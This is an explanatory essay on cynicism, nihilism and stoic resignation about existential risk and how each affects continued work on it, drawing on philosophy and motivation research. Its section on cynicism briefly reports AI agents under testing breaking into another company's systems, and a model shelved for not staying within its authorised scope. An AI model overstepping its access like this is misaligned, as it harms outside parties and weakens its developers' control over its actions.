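# Cynicism, nihilism and stoic resignation in the face of existential risk, and their effect on whether people keep working on it

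## The three responses and what it means to keep working

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), also includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches technological maturity in an irreversibly flawed form. Some people who study or read about these risks come to believe that such a catastrophe is likely. A few of them stop trusting anyone to prevent it (cynicism). Others stop caring what happens (nihilism) or calmly accept it (stoic resignation).

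Imagine three researchers in a small group working on engineered pandemics. Each puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 60%, well above the 10–20% that Bostrom called "fairly typical" in 2012 among people who had looked into the matter. On Monday, all three receive an email from a health ministry asking for comments by Friday on draft rules that would make companies screen synthetic DNA orders.

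The cynic reads the email aloud in a silly voice. She says the ministry will do whatever the companies have already asked for, and the consultation exists so that somebody can claim there was one. She deletes the email and spends the day on a pathogen detector, because a detector can work without a minister's cooperation. At six she is angry and still refreshing the news about the rules.

The nihilist has nothing against the ministry. He just can't see why it would matter if the rules passed, or if there were people around in 2100 to obey them. He pastes in last year's comment, changes the date, sends it before ten, and then finds there is nothing he wants to do. (He'll be in on Tuesday. It's a job.)

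The resigned researcher has slept well. She says it is out of her hands whether the world gets through the century, and last week she kindly said so to a frightened intern. She leaves the consultation to others and returns to a long paper on the history of quarantine, which she enjoys and is writing carefully.

### Probability, efficacy, value and feeling

The three agree on the probability, so it can't explain the difference between them. Somebody who says that a colleague "has given up hope" could be referring to her estimate of the probability, her belief about whether action can change it, how much she values the outcome, or how she feels about all this. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

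The estimate is a degree of belief, which Bostrom understands as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence. Pessimism here means the belief that a bad outcome is likely, which a cheerful person can hold. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses "existential risk pessimism" to mean only the claim that humanity faces high levels of risk.

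Efficacy is the belief that one's own action (personal efficacy) or a group's action (collective efficacy) can change the outcome. *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory* (Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues, 2027) follows Albert Bandura in separating a person's belief that she can carry out a task from her belief about what will follow if she does. The cynic is sure she could write an excellent comment on the draft rules but doubts that anyone would act on it, so a course in regulatory writing would not help her.

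Researchers can study how much people value the outcome without asking them for a probability. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. In a British online sample, 50 of the 213 people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order (about 23%) chose the difference between the second and third, which means they found extinction uniquely bad and not just somewhat worse than near-extinction. The researchers also recruited people through social media groups on existential risk and a newsletter of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective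 ways of doing good), keeping only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of these 28 people, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motivator for devoting oneself to prevention. But they recorded judgments and a stated priority, not hours worked or years stayed. People in such groups have also quite possibly met Parfit's argument already, so joining could just as well have led them to the judgment. Schubert and colleagues also found that, among 183 Americans, those who expected a better future for humanity tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. So someone who becomes more pessimistic about what the future would be like may come to value survival less, even if their estimate of the odds of extinction stays the same.

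People describe different feelings about existential risk. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about responses to fast AI progress, one person has a couple of months of low mood after AI advances faster than expected. Another likens life to crossing an incredibly high glass bridge and spends much of the time looking ahead. *Cultivating Valiance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on informal conversations with 30 people who work on existential risk. Some described grim determination, some said the work was right whatever the odds, and others were excited, as if they had landed in an adventure story. The essay relies on what these people said they felt, and because the writer sought out people whom the threat did not deter, it leaves out anyone who felt worse and left.

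### Pessimism does not entail fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, people commonly use the word for an attitude of resignation towards events they think inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes a sense closer to the one needed here, that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig thinks this barely coherent on its face. It is also hard to live by as a claim about everything, since even people who believe it look before crossing the road. As a claim about one particular outcome, though, it makes sense and is sometimes true. For example, Bostrom mentions the possibility that a physical process that began in a remote galaxy a billion years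 ago could destroy us at any moment, and fatalism about that is correct.

To see how pessimism and fatalism come apart, ask for two numbers where people usually give one. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if her group does its work and at 61% if the group disbands. She is a pessimist and not a fatalist. A colleague who says 60% in both cases is a pessimist and a fatalist. And somebody who says 2% in both cases, because things will sort themselves out, is a fatalist of the sunny kind. The bare figure of 60% can't distinguish the two pessimists, since any such figure already includes a guess about what people will do. (How big the gap must be before it justifies a career is a separate matter.)

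Pessimism implies fatalism only when catastrophe is certain, because only then will it happen whatever people do. Someone who hears "60%" and acts as though it meant "doomed" has added a premise. Bostrom makes a similar point about the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk completely, so the worst case is always extinction. The rule then amounts to advice to start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he calls tempting but implausible.

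Writers on climate change have made the same distinction. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt argues that people should avoid fatalism, but that pessimism is compatible with hope and has close ties to a tradition of activism. *Hope Without God?*, a review in the religious magazine First Things, summarizes her starting point by comparing pessimists to card players who expect to lose the game but do not always fold. The terms can be misleading, though. *Cultivating Valiance* uses "Strategic Fatalism" to describe people who think the odds of survival are too low and conclude that they had better raise them. That is nearly the opposite of fatalism, because trying to raise the odds assumes they are not fixed.

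### Low and high detachment

Detachment is how far a person has withdrawn emotional investment from the outcome. Bad news still hurts someone with low detachment. Mentally leaving the work behind in the evening is different, and a deeply invested person may do it every night. The cynic belongs near the low end because she is still disappointed, which she wouldn't be if nothing had been at stake for her. The nihilist and the resigned researcher belong near the high end. The scale is descriptive and implies no praise or blame, and it is not an established psychological theory.

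Each of these placements can be wrong. After enough institutions have let her down, a cynic may stop being angry and become indifferent, which makes her more like the nihilist even if she still sounds like a cynic. Meaningness' *The emotional dynamics of nihilism*, part of an online book about meaning, describes committed nihilists as people who still care, find this unacceptable, and have to suppress it. If that is right, some professed nihilists have low detachment and are working hard to hide it, perhaps from themselves. This is an essayist's account rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to judge someone's detachment by what he says about the universe.

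Calm is just as ambiguous. A resigned researcher who sleeps well may have let go of the outcome, or may still care about it a great deal and have stopped fighting the fear. *Cultivating Valiance* describes a shift somewhere between the two, in which a person stops basing her feelings on the probability of catastrophe and bases them on having done the right thing. She becomes somewhat more detached but keeps working.

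High detachment is attractive because it brings relief. "Soft salvation" is relief from distress about a catastrophe, gained by coming to terms with the catastrophe rather than averting it. This is also a descriptive label, not a term from established theory, but examples are easy to find. In *Embracing Apocalypse*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2026) describes an ambient terror that many people have been carrying, and concludes that a form of acceptance may be "our most necessary adaptation" rather than a failure. He also remarks that words like "collapse" have replaced words like "peace" and "environment", which gave people somewhere to start. The relief may be real, but it doesn't change the probability of the catastrophe unless the person who feels better then does something different.

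### What counts as keeping on

To "keep working" on a risk involves at least four things, which together make up engagement: entering the work, putting effort into it, staying in it, and choosing tasks that could change the outcome. This division resembles one in educational psychology. According to *Emotions and motivation in mathematics education*, motivation shapes the direction, intensity and persistence of what people do, including their choice of tasks. Entry and choice of task are both matters of direction, but separating them is useful because people can enter a field and still spend years on the wrong part of it.

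A stance may help with one of the four and harm another. The resigned researcher could easily outlast all her colleagues, and a survey that counted only who was still employed after five years would make resignation look good. But her quarantine paper was never going to change much. The cynic works late on a task she chose because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. That may be a good choice, or it may leave the most useful task on her list undone. The nihilist has stayed but puts in very little effort, and someone who became a nihilist at twenty might never have applied.

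Expectancy-value theory, a standard account of motivation, helps explain why a stance should affect one part and not another. Put simply, motivation rises with the value of the goal and the perceived effect of effort, and falls with cost. Eccles and Wigfield (2020), in *From Expectancy-Value theory to Situated Expectancy-Value Theory*, take expectations of success and the subjective value of a task to be the most direct psychological causes of what people choose to do, how well they do it and how engaged they are. They count cost as a component of value, while other researchers treat it as a separate term, as in the summary above.

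Cynicism makes people expect their efforts to achieve less, especially on tasks that depend on others. It therefore reduces collective efficacy first, and may not change how effective people think solitary technical work is. Fatalism makes people expect that nothing they do will affect the catastrophe.

Nihilism lowers the value a person places on the work, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Eccles and Wigfield include in value the enjoyment of doing a task and its usefulness for a person's other plans, and neither depends on whether humanity's survival matters. Eccles and colleagues are also mainly interested in why a person picks one option over another, and if every option loses value equally, their ranking stays the same. That would explain why a nihilist keeps working, since nothing else is worth doing either. On this reading, nihilists would put in less effort long before they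 quit.

Stoic resignation affects two terms, with opposite effects on motivation. Accepting that the outcome is outside one's control lowers the perceived effect of effort. It may also lower cost, which includes the stress, worry and anxiety a task brings (*International Students' Motivation to Study Abroad* lists these as emotional cost). A researcher who no longer dreads opening her files has one less reason to avoid them. The theory does not establish which effect is larger.

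Low odds of success do not always make a goal less valuable to people. Eccles and Wigfield recall that an earlier theorist, John Atkinson, defined the value of success as the inverse of its expected likelihood, so the least likely success is by definition the most valuable. They found this too constraining and let value and likelihood vary separately. Still, the people in *Cultivating Valiance* who were thrilled by the scale of the challenge would fit Atkinson's definition rather well.

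This model comes from research on education. Eccles and her colleagues developed it in the early 1980s to study questions such as why girls were less likely than boys to take advanced mathematics, and they followed children and adolescents, not people who expect the world to end. Even in that research, by middle childhood, pupils' answers about their ability, their expected success and the difficulty of the task correlated so closely that the researchers merged them into a single measure, which they now think was probably a mistake. A questionnaire on catastrophe could similarly fail to separate people's beliefs about its probability from their sense of efficacy and their mood.

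The model is also a loop, since today's choices become tomorrow's past experience. Hannah Ritchie describes such a loop for climate change in *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where the idea that it is "too late" to cut emissions feeds cynicism and despair and so puts the world on a worse path. Similarly, if the cynic who deleted the email sends no comment and the ministry then adopts weak rules, she will take the result as proof that she was right about the ministry, and the next consultation will seem even less worth a morning of her time.

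## Cynicism and the loss of trust in people and institutions

Cynicism is the expectation that people and institutions will act from self-interest and fail. Some of them do, and the cynic in the pandemic group may be right about the ministry. The best case for cynicism should therefore come before any account of how it affects the people who hold it.

### The cynic's case

The case for cynicism is easiest to make about advanced AI. The companies building it might all be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and a less cautious company builds the dangerous system anyway. So each company carries on and points to the others, whether its chief executive is sincere or greedy. Governments could end the race, but they want the investment, the tax revenue and a lead over other countries, and many of the people who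 best understand the technology work for the companies that sell it. Safety researchers produce evaluations and papers that help a company reassure regulators and recruit conscientious people, so anyone who joins a safety team may be speeding up the development she fears.

Parts of the cynical view are predictions that can be checked. If companies race because their rivals do, none of the leaders should slow down while the others carry on. If money drives government policy, draft rules should get weaker after companies lobby against them, and comparing the drafts with lobbying records would show whether they did. If safety work is mainly cover, safety teams should almost never delay a product. The remaining claim, that a company which does delay a product isn't sincere, is about motive. It is much harder to check, and cynics tend to rely on it heavily.

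The prediction about racing held up well in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change made the cynic's argument company policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

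Events since July have shown that the flat claim that no leading AI company will ever slow down of its own accord is false. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training again, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it had also put off releasing a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

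A cynic can reasonably point out that the completed pauses lasted only weeks and came after embarrassing incidents, and that a company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop. This suggests a narrower claim, that companies pause when their own systems have caused trouble and resume as soon as the trouble looks manageable. The record so far fits that claim fairly well. The shelved model is an awkward case because the warning came from internal tests, although a product that acts outside its instructions is also a liability. A company that stopped for a year because of a forecast, while its rivals carried on, would refute the claim. A cynic who would insist that even this company must have had a commercial reason is no longer making a claim that evidence could test.

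### Ancient and modern cynics

The first Cynics were Greek philosophers who acted on their low opinion of society. Diogenes, who supposedly lived in a tub, mocked respectable people and wanted nothing they could give him. In *Critique of Cynical Reason*, the German philosopher Sloterdijk (1987) calls this attitude "kynicism" to distinguish it from modern cynicism. The kynic was an outsider and a moralist who laughed at the powerful from below.

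Sloterdijk finds the modern cynic on boards and in parliaments, faculties, law offices and publishing houses, where he no longer stands out, and defines his state of mind as "enlightened false consciousness". In the Marxist tradition, false consciousness is roughly a mistaken picture of society that leads people to serve arrangements they would otherwise reject, and the cure is to show them the mistake. This doesn't work on the modern cynic because he has already seen the mistake. He knows what is wrong with his institution and privately agrees with its critics, but he keeps working there because of his circumstances and his instinct for self-preservation. He can always add that "Others would do it anyway, perhaps worse", and he may even feel that he is making a sacrifice.

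Sloterdijk describes cynics as borderline melancholics who keep their depression under control, and he thinks their essential trait is that they can go on working whatever happens. If he is right, attendance records would miss this sort of cynicism, because it affects which tasks people are willing to do. An engineer who thinks her company is reckless might stay because she believes somebody worse would replace her. If she is right, staying does some good. She could test her belief by finding out who else applied for the job and what they would have done differently, but Sloterdijk's cynic would treat the matter as settled.

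Sloterdijk describes this cynicism but does not survey how common it is. Andreas Huyssen, who wrote the foreword to the English edition, suspects that it is less widespread than the book implies. He thinks the description best fits a generation of middle-aged male professionals and intellectuals whose political hopes had collapsed after the 1960s. People working on existential risk may or may not resemble them, but many are also educated and have large hopes, so the same cynicism could plausibly be found among them.

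### How distrust confirms itself

Distrust within a group can be self-fulfilling, just as a cynic who never sends her comment to a ministry can help prove herself right about it. Someone who expects her colleagues to let her down loses her sense of collective efficacy, the belief that the group can achieve its goals together, and withholds her own contribution. The others notice and lower their expectations too, until the project fails for lack of people and everyone's distrust looks justified.

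Suppose ten researchers at ten institutes could build a shared early-warning system for new pathogens. It will work only if at least seven of them each spend a month on it, and only those who do can use it. Each researcher values a working system at two months of her time, so she joins if she thinks there is a better than even chance that at least six of the other nine will join.

If each of the ten researchers thinks that any given colleague is 80% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that at least six colleagues will join is 91%, so all ten join and the system works. If each thinks the likelihood is 60%, the chance drops to 48%, which is just below even, so nobody joins.

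| Expected chance that each colleague joins | Chance that at least six of nine join | Chance that exactly six of nine join |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 70% | 73% | 27% |
| 60% | 48% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 40% | 10% | 7% |

The ten people who expected 60% turnout were just as willing to take part as the ten who expected 80%, and differed only in what they expected of one another. Nobody in the 60% group took part, and none of them learned that the other nine were waiting for the same thing. After seeing a turnout of zero, they would probably expect less than 60% next year.

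A few cynics who can't be persuaded make this much worse. Suppose three of the ten will never join and everyone knows it. The project then needs all of the remaining seven. If one of them thinks each of the other six is 80% likely to join, the chance that all six will is only 26%. The seven would have to consider each other about 89% likely to join before the project could start.

But the effect depends on who benefits. Preventing a pandemic also protects people who did nothing to prevent it. Suppose one researcher cares only whether the system exists, not whether she has access to it. Her month then makes a difference only if exactly six others join, because with fewer the system fails anyway and with more it works without her. The last column of the table gives that chance, which is higher at 60% than at 80%. Mild distrust therefore gives her more reason to take part, because the group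 is more likely to be one person short. But at 40% the chance is only 7%, so a thorough cynic has much less reason to join.

The ten could also solve their problem without trusting each other more. Each could sign a pledge that binds her only once seven people have signed. A suspicious person can sign it at very little risk if she believes somebody will enforce it.

### What researchers have measured

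Most research on cynicism comes from ordinary workplaces and national surveys, so it describes nurses, office staff and the general public rather than people trying to prevent a catastrophe. It does offer some evidence on whether cynics lose out by refusing to cooperate. In *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income* (2016), the psychologists Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht used two nationally representative American surveys that followed the same people over time. Those who began with more cynical beliefs about human nature had lower incomes than others nine years later in one survey and two years later in the other. In a German panel, cynical people's incomes grew less over nine years. A further study found that the effect did not depend on differences in the "Big Five" personality traits.

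Stavrova and Ehlebracht then compared 41 countries. The income penalty for cynicism was smaller where people did little to help one another, where homicide rates were high and where cynicism was common. This is consistent with cynics losing money by turning down good offers, since they would lose less where such offers are rare. They call this first evidence for the mechanism tentative. Income is an outcome rather than a stated intention, but it is weak evidence of whether a cynic would work less hard on a risk she cared about.

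Studies of organisational cynicism come closer to measuring engagement. Organisational cynicism combines a belief that one's employer lacks integrity, negative feelings towards it and a tendency to disparage it. Dan Chiaburu and colleagues (2013) conducted a meta-analysis of 34 independent samples with 9,186 people. QIC-WD's *Organizational Cynicism* (2021), a summary of the research for people who work in child welfare, reports that cynicism had a strong negative correlation with job satisfaction and commitment, a moderate positive one with the intention to quit, and a weak negative one with job performance. Cynical employees were thus somewhat like the person Sloterdijk describes, in that they tended to be unhappy but did their jobs only slightly worse.

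Cynicism and lack of trust predicted different outcomes. In-Sue Oh, one of Chiaburu's co-authors, says in Fox School of Business' *Fox researcher finds cynical employees affect work environment more affirmative* (2014) that trust better predicted commitment and the intention to leave, while cynicism better predicted performance. A research group that wins back its members' trust might therefore keep them in their jobs without restoring their effort. Oh also says that injustice and lack of support at work influenced cynicism more than a cynical personality did, though QIC-WD notes that the research had not established cause.

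The relation to bad conduct looks stronger. *Investigation of the relationship between organizational cynicism and counterproductive work behaviors* (2025) pooled 22 studies with 7,331 participants in nine countries. These behaviours ranged from long breaks and deliberately slow work to theft and sabotage. Their correlation with organisational cynicism was 0.448, which means the two share about 20% of their variation. Cynics may meet their targets but behave badly in other ways. People who admit to disliking their employer may also be more willing to admit to bad conduct.

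Most evidence on cynicism and leaving a job concerns people's intentions rather than actual departures. *Examining the Mediating Role of Organisational Support* (Cicek, Turkmenoglu and Ozbilgin, 2021) surveyed 289 employees and managers at 54 technology firms in Istanbul. Cynical thoughts and feelings about the firm predicted the intention to leave, and how supported people felt by the firm mediated this link. *The negative impact of organizational cynicism on physicians and nurses* studied 205 physicians and 842 nurses, and found that interest in leaving was associated with cynicism as a personality trait, cynicism about the hospital and cynicism about one's own department.

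*Organizational cynicism bases and consequences* reports an exception to this pattern. People who were more cynical about society in general had higher job satisfaction and commitment. They may value a decent workplace more because they think badly of the world outside it. This would fit the pandemic cynic, who has little regard for the ministry but works late on her detector. If the finding holds more widely, cynicism about governments does not necessarily drive people out of a small group they trust, although it may well keep them away from any task that involves a government.

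### Cause of withdrawal, or an early form of it

The psychologist Christina Maslach divides burnout into exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of professional efficacy. Her "cynicism" is indifference to one's work rather than a low opinion of other people's motives. *Organizational Cynicism and Its Impact on Organizational Pride in Industrial Organizations* calls it "work cynicism" and lists it separately from cynicism about society or about organisational change. An exhausted civil servant can become indifferent to her files without forming any view of ministers' motives. Someone who still follows the news angrily is not detached in this sense.

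This makes it hard to say whether cynicism causes people to withdraw. Cynicism in Maslach's sense is already a kind of withdrawal, so we should expect the two to correlate. Measures of organisational cynicism have a milder version of the same problem. QIC-WD gives this example of a questionnaire item: "I've pretty much given up trying to make suggestions for improvements around here." Anyone who agrees has stopped doing one part of her job. If scores then correlate with low effort, that is partly because the questionnaire already measures low effort.

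When cynicism is only a belief about motives, it could come before or after withdrawal. *Organizational cynicism and job burnout* treats it as a risk factor for burnout, because employees who doubt the motives behind their organisation's policies take less initiative, so they gain fewer of the resources that would have kept them going, and eventually burn out. An article in The Psychologist about research on cynicism and power raises the opposite possibility, that people who miss out on a promotion become more cynical and then less likely to seek or get the next one. The income surveys recorded beliefs first and pay years later, which is some evidence that cynicism can lower pay. But an earlier disappointment could have produced both the cynicism and the poor pay.

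Both probably happen, in different people or in the same person at different times. Researchers could find out which is more common in work on existential risk by asking newcomers every year what they expect of institutions, how tired they are and which tasks they have taken on, and seeing which answer changes first. The order matters because someone whose cynicism began with exhaustion probably needs a holiday or a smaller workload, and a list of ministries that once changed their positions won't help her much. The list might help someone who is well rested but believes that ministries never change their positions.

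### Scepticism and the uses of distrust

Distrust can also lead people to useful work. Someone who expects a company to act from self-interest won't settle for a promise. She will ask for an outside audit, a law with penalties, or legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing, all of which can restrain a company even if its promises are insincere. She is also less likely to believe false reassurances. If a regulator wrongly announces that a problem is under control, trusting people move on to something else, and there may be nobody left working on it.

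In the podcast episode *In Praise of Cynicism*, the psychologist Thomas Doherty and Panu Pihkala, who studies environmental emotions, discuss cynicism as a form of protection. Doherty also defends it, suggesting that it is sometimes just realism about the world. He directs his own misanthropy at human systems, which people made and can change. He recalls a man who contrasted inaction on climate change with the Second World War, when Americans recycled, conserved and grew their own vegetables. The comparison seemed to imply that people are lazy, but Doherty answered that the wartime government had mobilised the whole economy as well as asking households to do more. People can campaign for government mobilisation, whereas if the problem is laziness, there is little to do except complain.

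Each of these uses of distrust requires somebody to be trustworthy. An audit is worth paying for only if the auditor might be honest, so a cynic who distrusts the auditors as much as the company has no reason to want one. A whistleblower who has given up on her managers must still expect a court, a journalist or the public to respond. The AI company employees who signed an open letter in 2026 presumably thought that someone would read it.

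The useful attitude here is scepticism, which responds to evidence, unlike cynicism in the strict sense. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a company is sincere about safety at 20%. She thinks that after a bad test result a sincere company would pause 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. Her estimate then rises to 50% if the company pauses and falls to about 6% if it carries on.

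The cynic also starts at 20%, but she says that an insincere company would pause just as often as a sincere one, for the publicity. A pause therefore gives her no reason to change her estimate. But if both kinds of company pause 80% of the time, both carry on 20% of the time, so her estimate shouldn't change when a company carries on either. In practice she will probably count that as proof that she was right. A person who took Anthropic's decision in February 2026 as evidence that companies put the race first has to take the pauses that summer as at least some evidence against that view. She can decide that the pauses are weak evidence, but she can't dismiss them entirely and still count the February decision.

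People tend to think of cynics as clever. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described a cynical and an idealistic person to 195 people recruited online and asked which would do better at various tasks. Participants chose the cynic for 70% of the intellectual tasks and abilities, such as solving a mathematical problem, but for only 6% of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. The 70% is well above the 50% that would show no preference (effect size d = 0.76). When the researchers replaced "idealistic" with "positive" and dropped the social tasks, the figure fell to 56% and the effect size to 0.20. Much of the cynic's advantage in the first experiment may therefore have come from the comparison with an idealist.

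Cynical people's reputation for being clever turned out to be undeserved. In data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that cynical people generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability and academic competence. More competent people tended to be cynical only where it was justified, as in countries with corrupt institutions and weak rule of law, while less competent people were cynical everywhere. They suggest that blanket cynicism may be a sensible default for people who can't easily tell when others are cheating them. The pandemic researcher has less excuse for it, since she knows the field and could read the ministry's earlier consultations to see whether any comment ever changed a rule.

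## Nihilism and the loss of reasons to care

If the ministry publishes weak rules on DNA screening, the cynic in the pandemic group will be furious, while the nihilist will shrug. He might give any of three reasons, each commonly called nihilism.

Someone who sees no reason to care about humanity's survival might say that nothing has value, including survival, happiness and the relief of pain. They might say that many things have value but humanity's survival isn't one of them, or even that the world would be better without people. Or they might say that things matter, but nothing we do lasts.

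If nothing has value, someone has no reason to write a careful comment on rules meant to prevent outbreaks. If only survival lacks value, they lose the reason that sets extinction apart from lesser disasters, but they can still want to stop a pandemic from hurting and killing people. If the trouble is that nothing lasts, they haven't lost any reason, because a rule that prevents an outbreak in 2031 spares people a horrible illness that year even though the sun will eventually die.

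### Nothing lasts

People easily move from believing that nothing lasts to believing that nothing matters. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book about the study of existential risk, quotes the fable that opens an essay Friedrich Nietzsche drafted in 1873. Clever animals on some star invent knowledge, the star cools, the animals die, and nothing will have happened. The fable is literally only about impermanence, but it can easily leave readers feeling that the animals might as well not have bothered. Nietzsche concluded that impermanence freed people from having to find a higher meaning in their suffering. Søren Kierkegaard had taken a gloomier view in 1843, writing that life would be empty and comfortless if generations merely replaced one another like leaves in a forest. He thought only Christian faith could rescue it.

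Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, responds to the common remark that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also doubts that permanence would help, because if our concerns are absurd today, it is hard to see how their still mattering in a million years would change that.

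The argument depends heavily on the words "by the same token". Somebody who thinks that only permanent achievements count can deny that importance works the same way in both directions. But she then has to explain why relieving a child's pain this afternoon is worthless unless somebody benefits from it forever, and few people would seriously claim that.

The remark is also an odd excuse for giving up work on existential risk in particular. Whether anyone is alive in a million years may depend on what people do this century, so if any present actions will still matter then, efforts to reduce existential risk are the best candidates.

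### Nothing has value

In notebooks from 1887, published after his death in *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche described nihilism as the condition in which people's highest values have lost their worth and they can no longer answer the question "why?". He distinguished passive from active nihilism. The passive nihilist is tired, can't believe in the old goals any more, and looks for whatever soothes or numbs him. The active nihilist is strong enough to have outgrown the old goals and sets about destroying them, but isn't strong enough to create new ones.

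The man who pasted last year's comment into an email is a passive nihilist. An active nihilist would be a much more worrying colleague, because he might find a catastrophe attractive as a way to sweep away the existing order.

Nietzsche regarded nihilism as a pathological transitional stage. He considered it pathological because people see one interpretation of the world collapse and make the enormous generalisation that there is no meaning of any kind. Someone who has organised her life around a single treaty or theory of human progress can make the same inference when it fails.

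Nagel has a reply even to people who conclude that nothing matters and continue to believe it. He thinks life is absurd because we can't help taking it seriously, yet can always step back and see that we can't justify this seriousness from outside. From that distance nothing seems to matter, but then it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Despair is therefore no better justified than ambition, and Nagel recommends irony instead. A researcher who says "nothing matters, so I should stop" is relying on a value he claims not to hold, perhaps the worth of his own time or of being honest with himself.

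A critic could reply that, by Nagel's own reasoning, it can't matter whether people live ironically or in despair, so his preference for irony is just a taste. That seems right. Nagel's argument removes the reason to stop working but gives no reason to continue, so the decision depends on habit, salary and temperament.

Few people are certain that nothing has value, though, and any doubt changes how they should decide. Suppose the researcher is 95% sure. Spending the morning on a careful comment matters only if he is wrong, and so does losing the morning. He should therefore decide exactly as he would if he were sure that things mattered. The philosopher Jacob Ross defended reasoning of this kind in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), but someone can accept all of it and still feel no motivation to act.

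### Extinction as no loss

Some pessimists believe firmly in value but think human existence has too little of it. In *The Last Messiah* (1933), the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe argued that human consciousness is an evolutionary accident, like antlers too heavy for the deer. He thought we understand suffering and death better than we can bear to, and that we cope by shutting out disturbing thoughts, distracting ourselves, turning the pain into art, or "anchoring" ourselves to something such as God, the state or the future. On this view, a career spent saving humanity would serve well as an anchor. The prophet of the title tells people to stop having children and leave the earth silent.

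David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar reasons that pain is bad and pleasure is good for a person who exists. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that, other things being equal, it would be better if humanity died out sooner rather than later.

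Many philosophers reject Benatar's asymmetry. They argue that if the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure can be bad when nobody exists to miss it, or else both are neutral. The asymmetry also implies that a life of constant joy, apart from one pinprick, would have been better never started. Benatar accepts this, but most people will take it as a sign of a mistake earlier in the argument. Zapffe's theory shares cynicism's defect of fitting any evidence, because he can treat every contented person as someone who is coping well.

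Accepting Benatar's pessimism would affect a person's choice of task much more than their willingness to work. Benatar distinguishes extinction through killing from extinction through people not having children, and he thinks death harms those who already exist. His followers would therefore still have reason to help prevent an engineered pandemic, which would kill people who want to live. They would have no reason to stock a refuge so that survivors could repopulate the earth, or to worry about a slow and painless decline in births. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes futures in which humanity survives in an irreversibly flawed form, and a pessimist might work especially hard to prevent a future full of suffering.

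### How expecting extinction drains other projects

The arguments so far concern people who become nihilists by thinking about value. People may also become nihilists by thinking about humanity's odds of survival. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine living out a normal life knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after we die, with no religious sense.

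He thinks most of us would be dismayed, even though the asteroid would not shorten our own lives by a day, and many would lose interest in what they had been doing. Few would say "so what?" or weigh the joy and misery that the collision would end to decide whether to welcome it. Cancer research would suffer badly, because a cure may be far off and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. Much other science would suffer too, along with political activism, construction and the reform of institutions.

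Some of this dismay would be grief for friends and children, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is growing old. James imagines apathy so widespread that the government sets up porn shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler supposes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

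He then compares it with ordinary mortality. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Scientists willingly do research that won't produce results in their lifetimes. So in one respect our projects depend more on the survival of strangers, many of them not yet born, than on our own.

Scheffler also thinks that believing in a future wouldn't be enough. If an all-powerful being offered either to restore humanity's future or to give us a drug that made us falsely believe in it, we wouldn't regard the two as equally good. We take the worth of our work to depend on whether there will be people, not just on our confidence that there will be.

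If Scheffler is right, some nihilism is an effect of believing in doom. A researcher comes to expect extinction, her projects lose their point one after another, and eventually she says that nothing matters. She may sincerely take this for an insight about value. But if she would go straight back to her old plans when her estimate of the risk of extinction dropped from 60% to 2%, she never thought that nothing had value. Her mood also gives her no further evidence for giving up, since it came from the estimate.

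The same argument gives her a reason to prevent extinction. Scheffler lists things that would still matter in a doomed world, including relief from severe pain, probably friendship, and the future of humanity. People in the infertile world are miserable because they care very much that there will be no more people. So expecting extinction takes away the point of cancer research but not the wish to prevent extinction.

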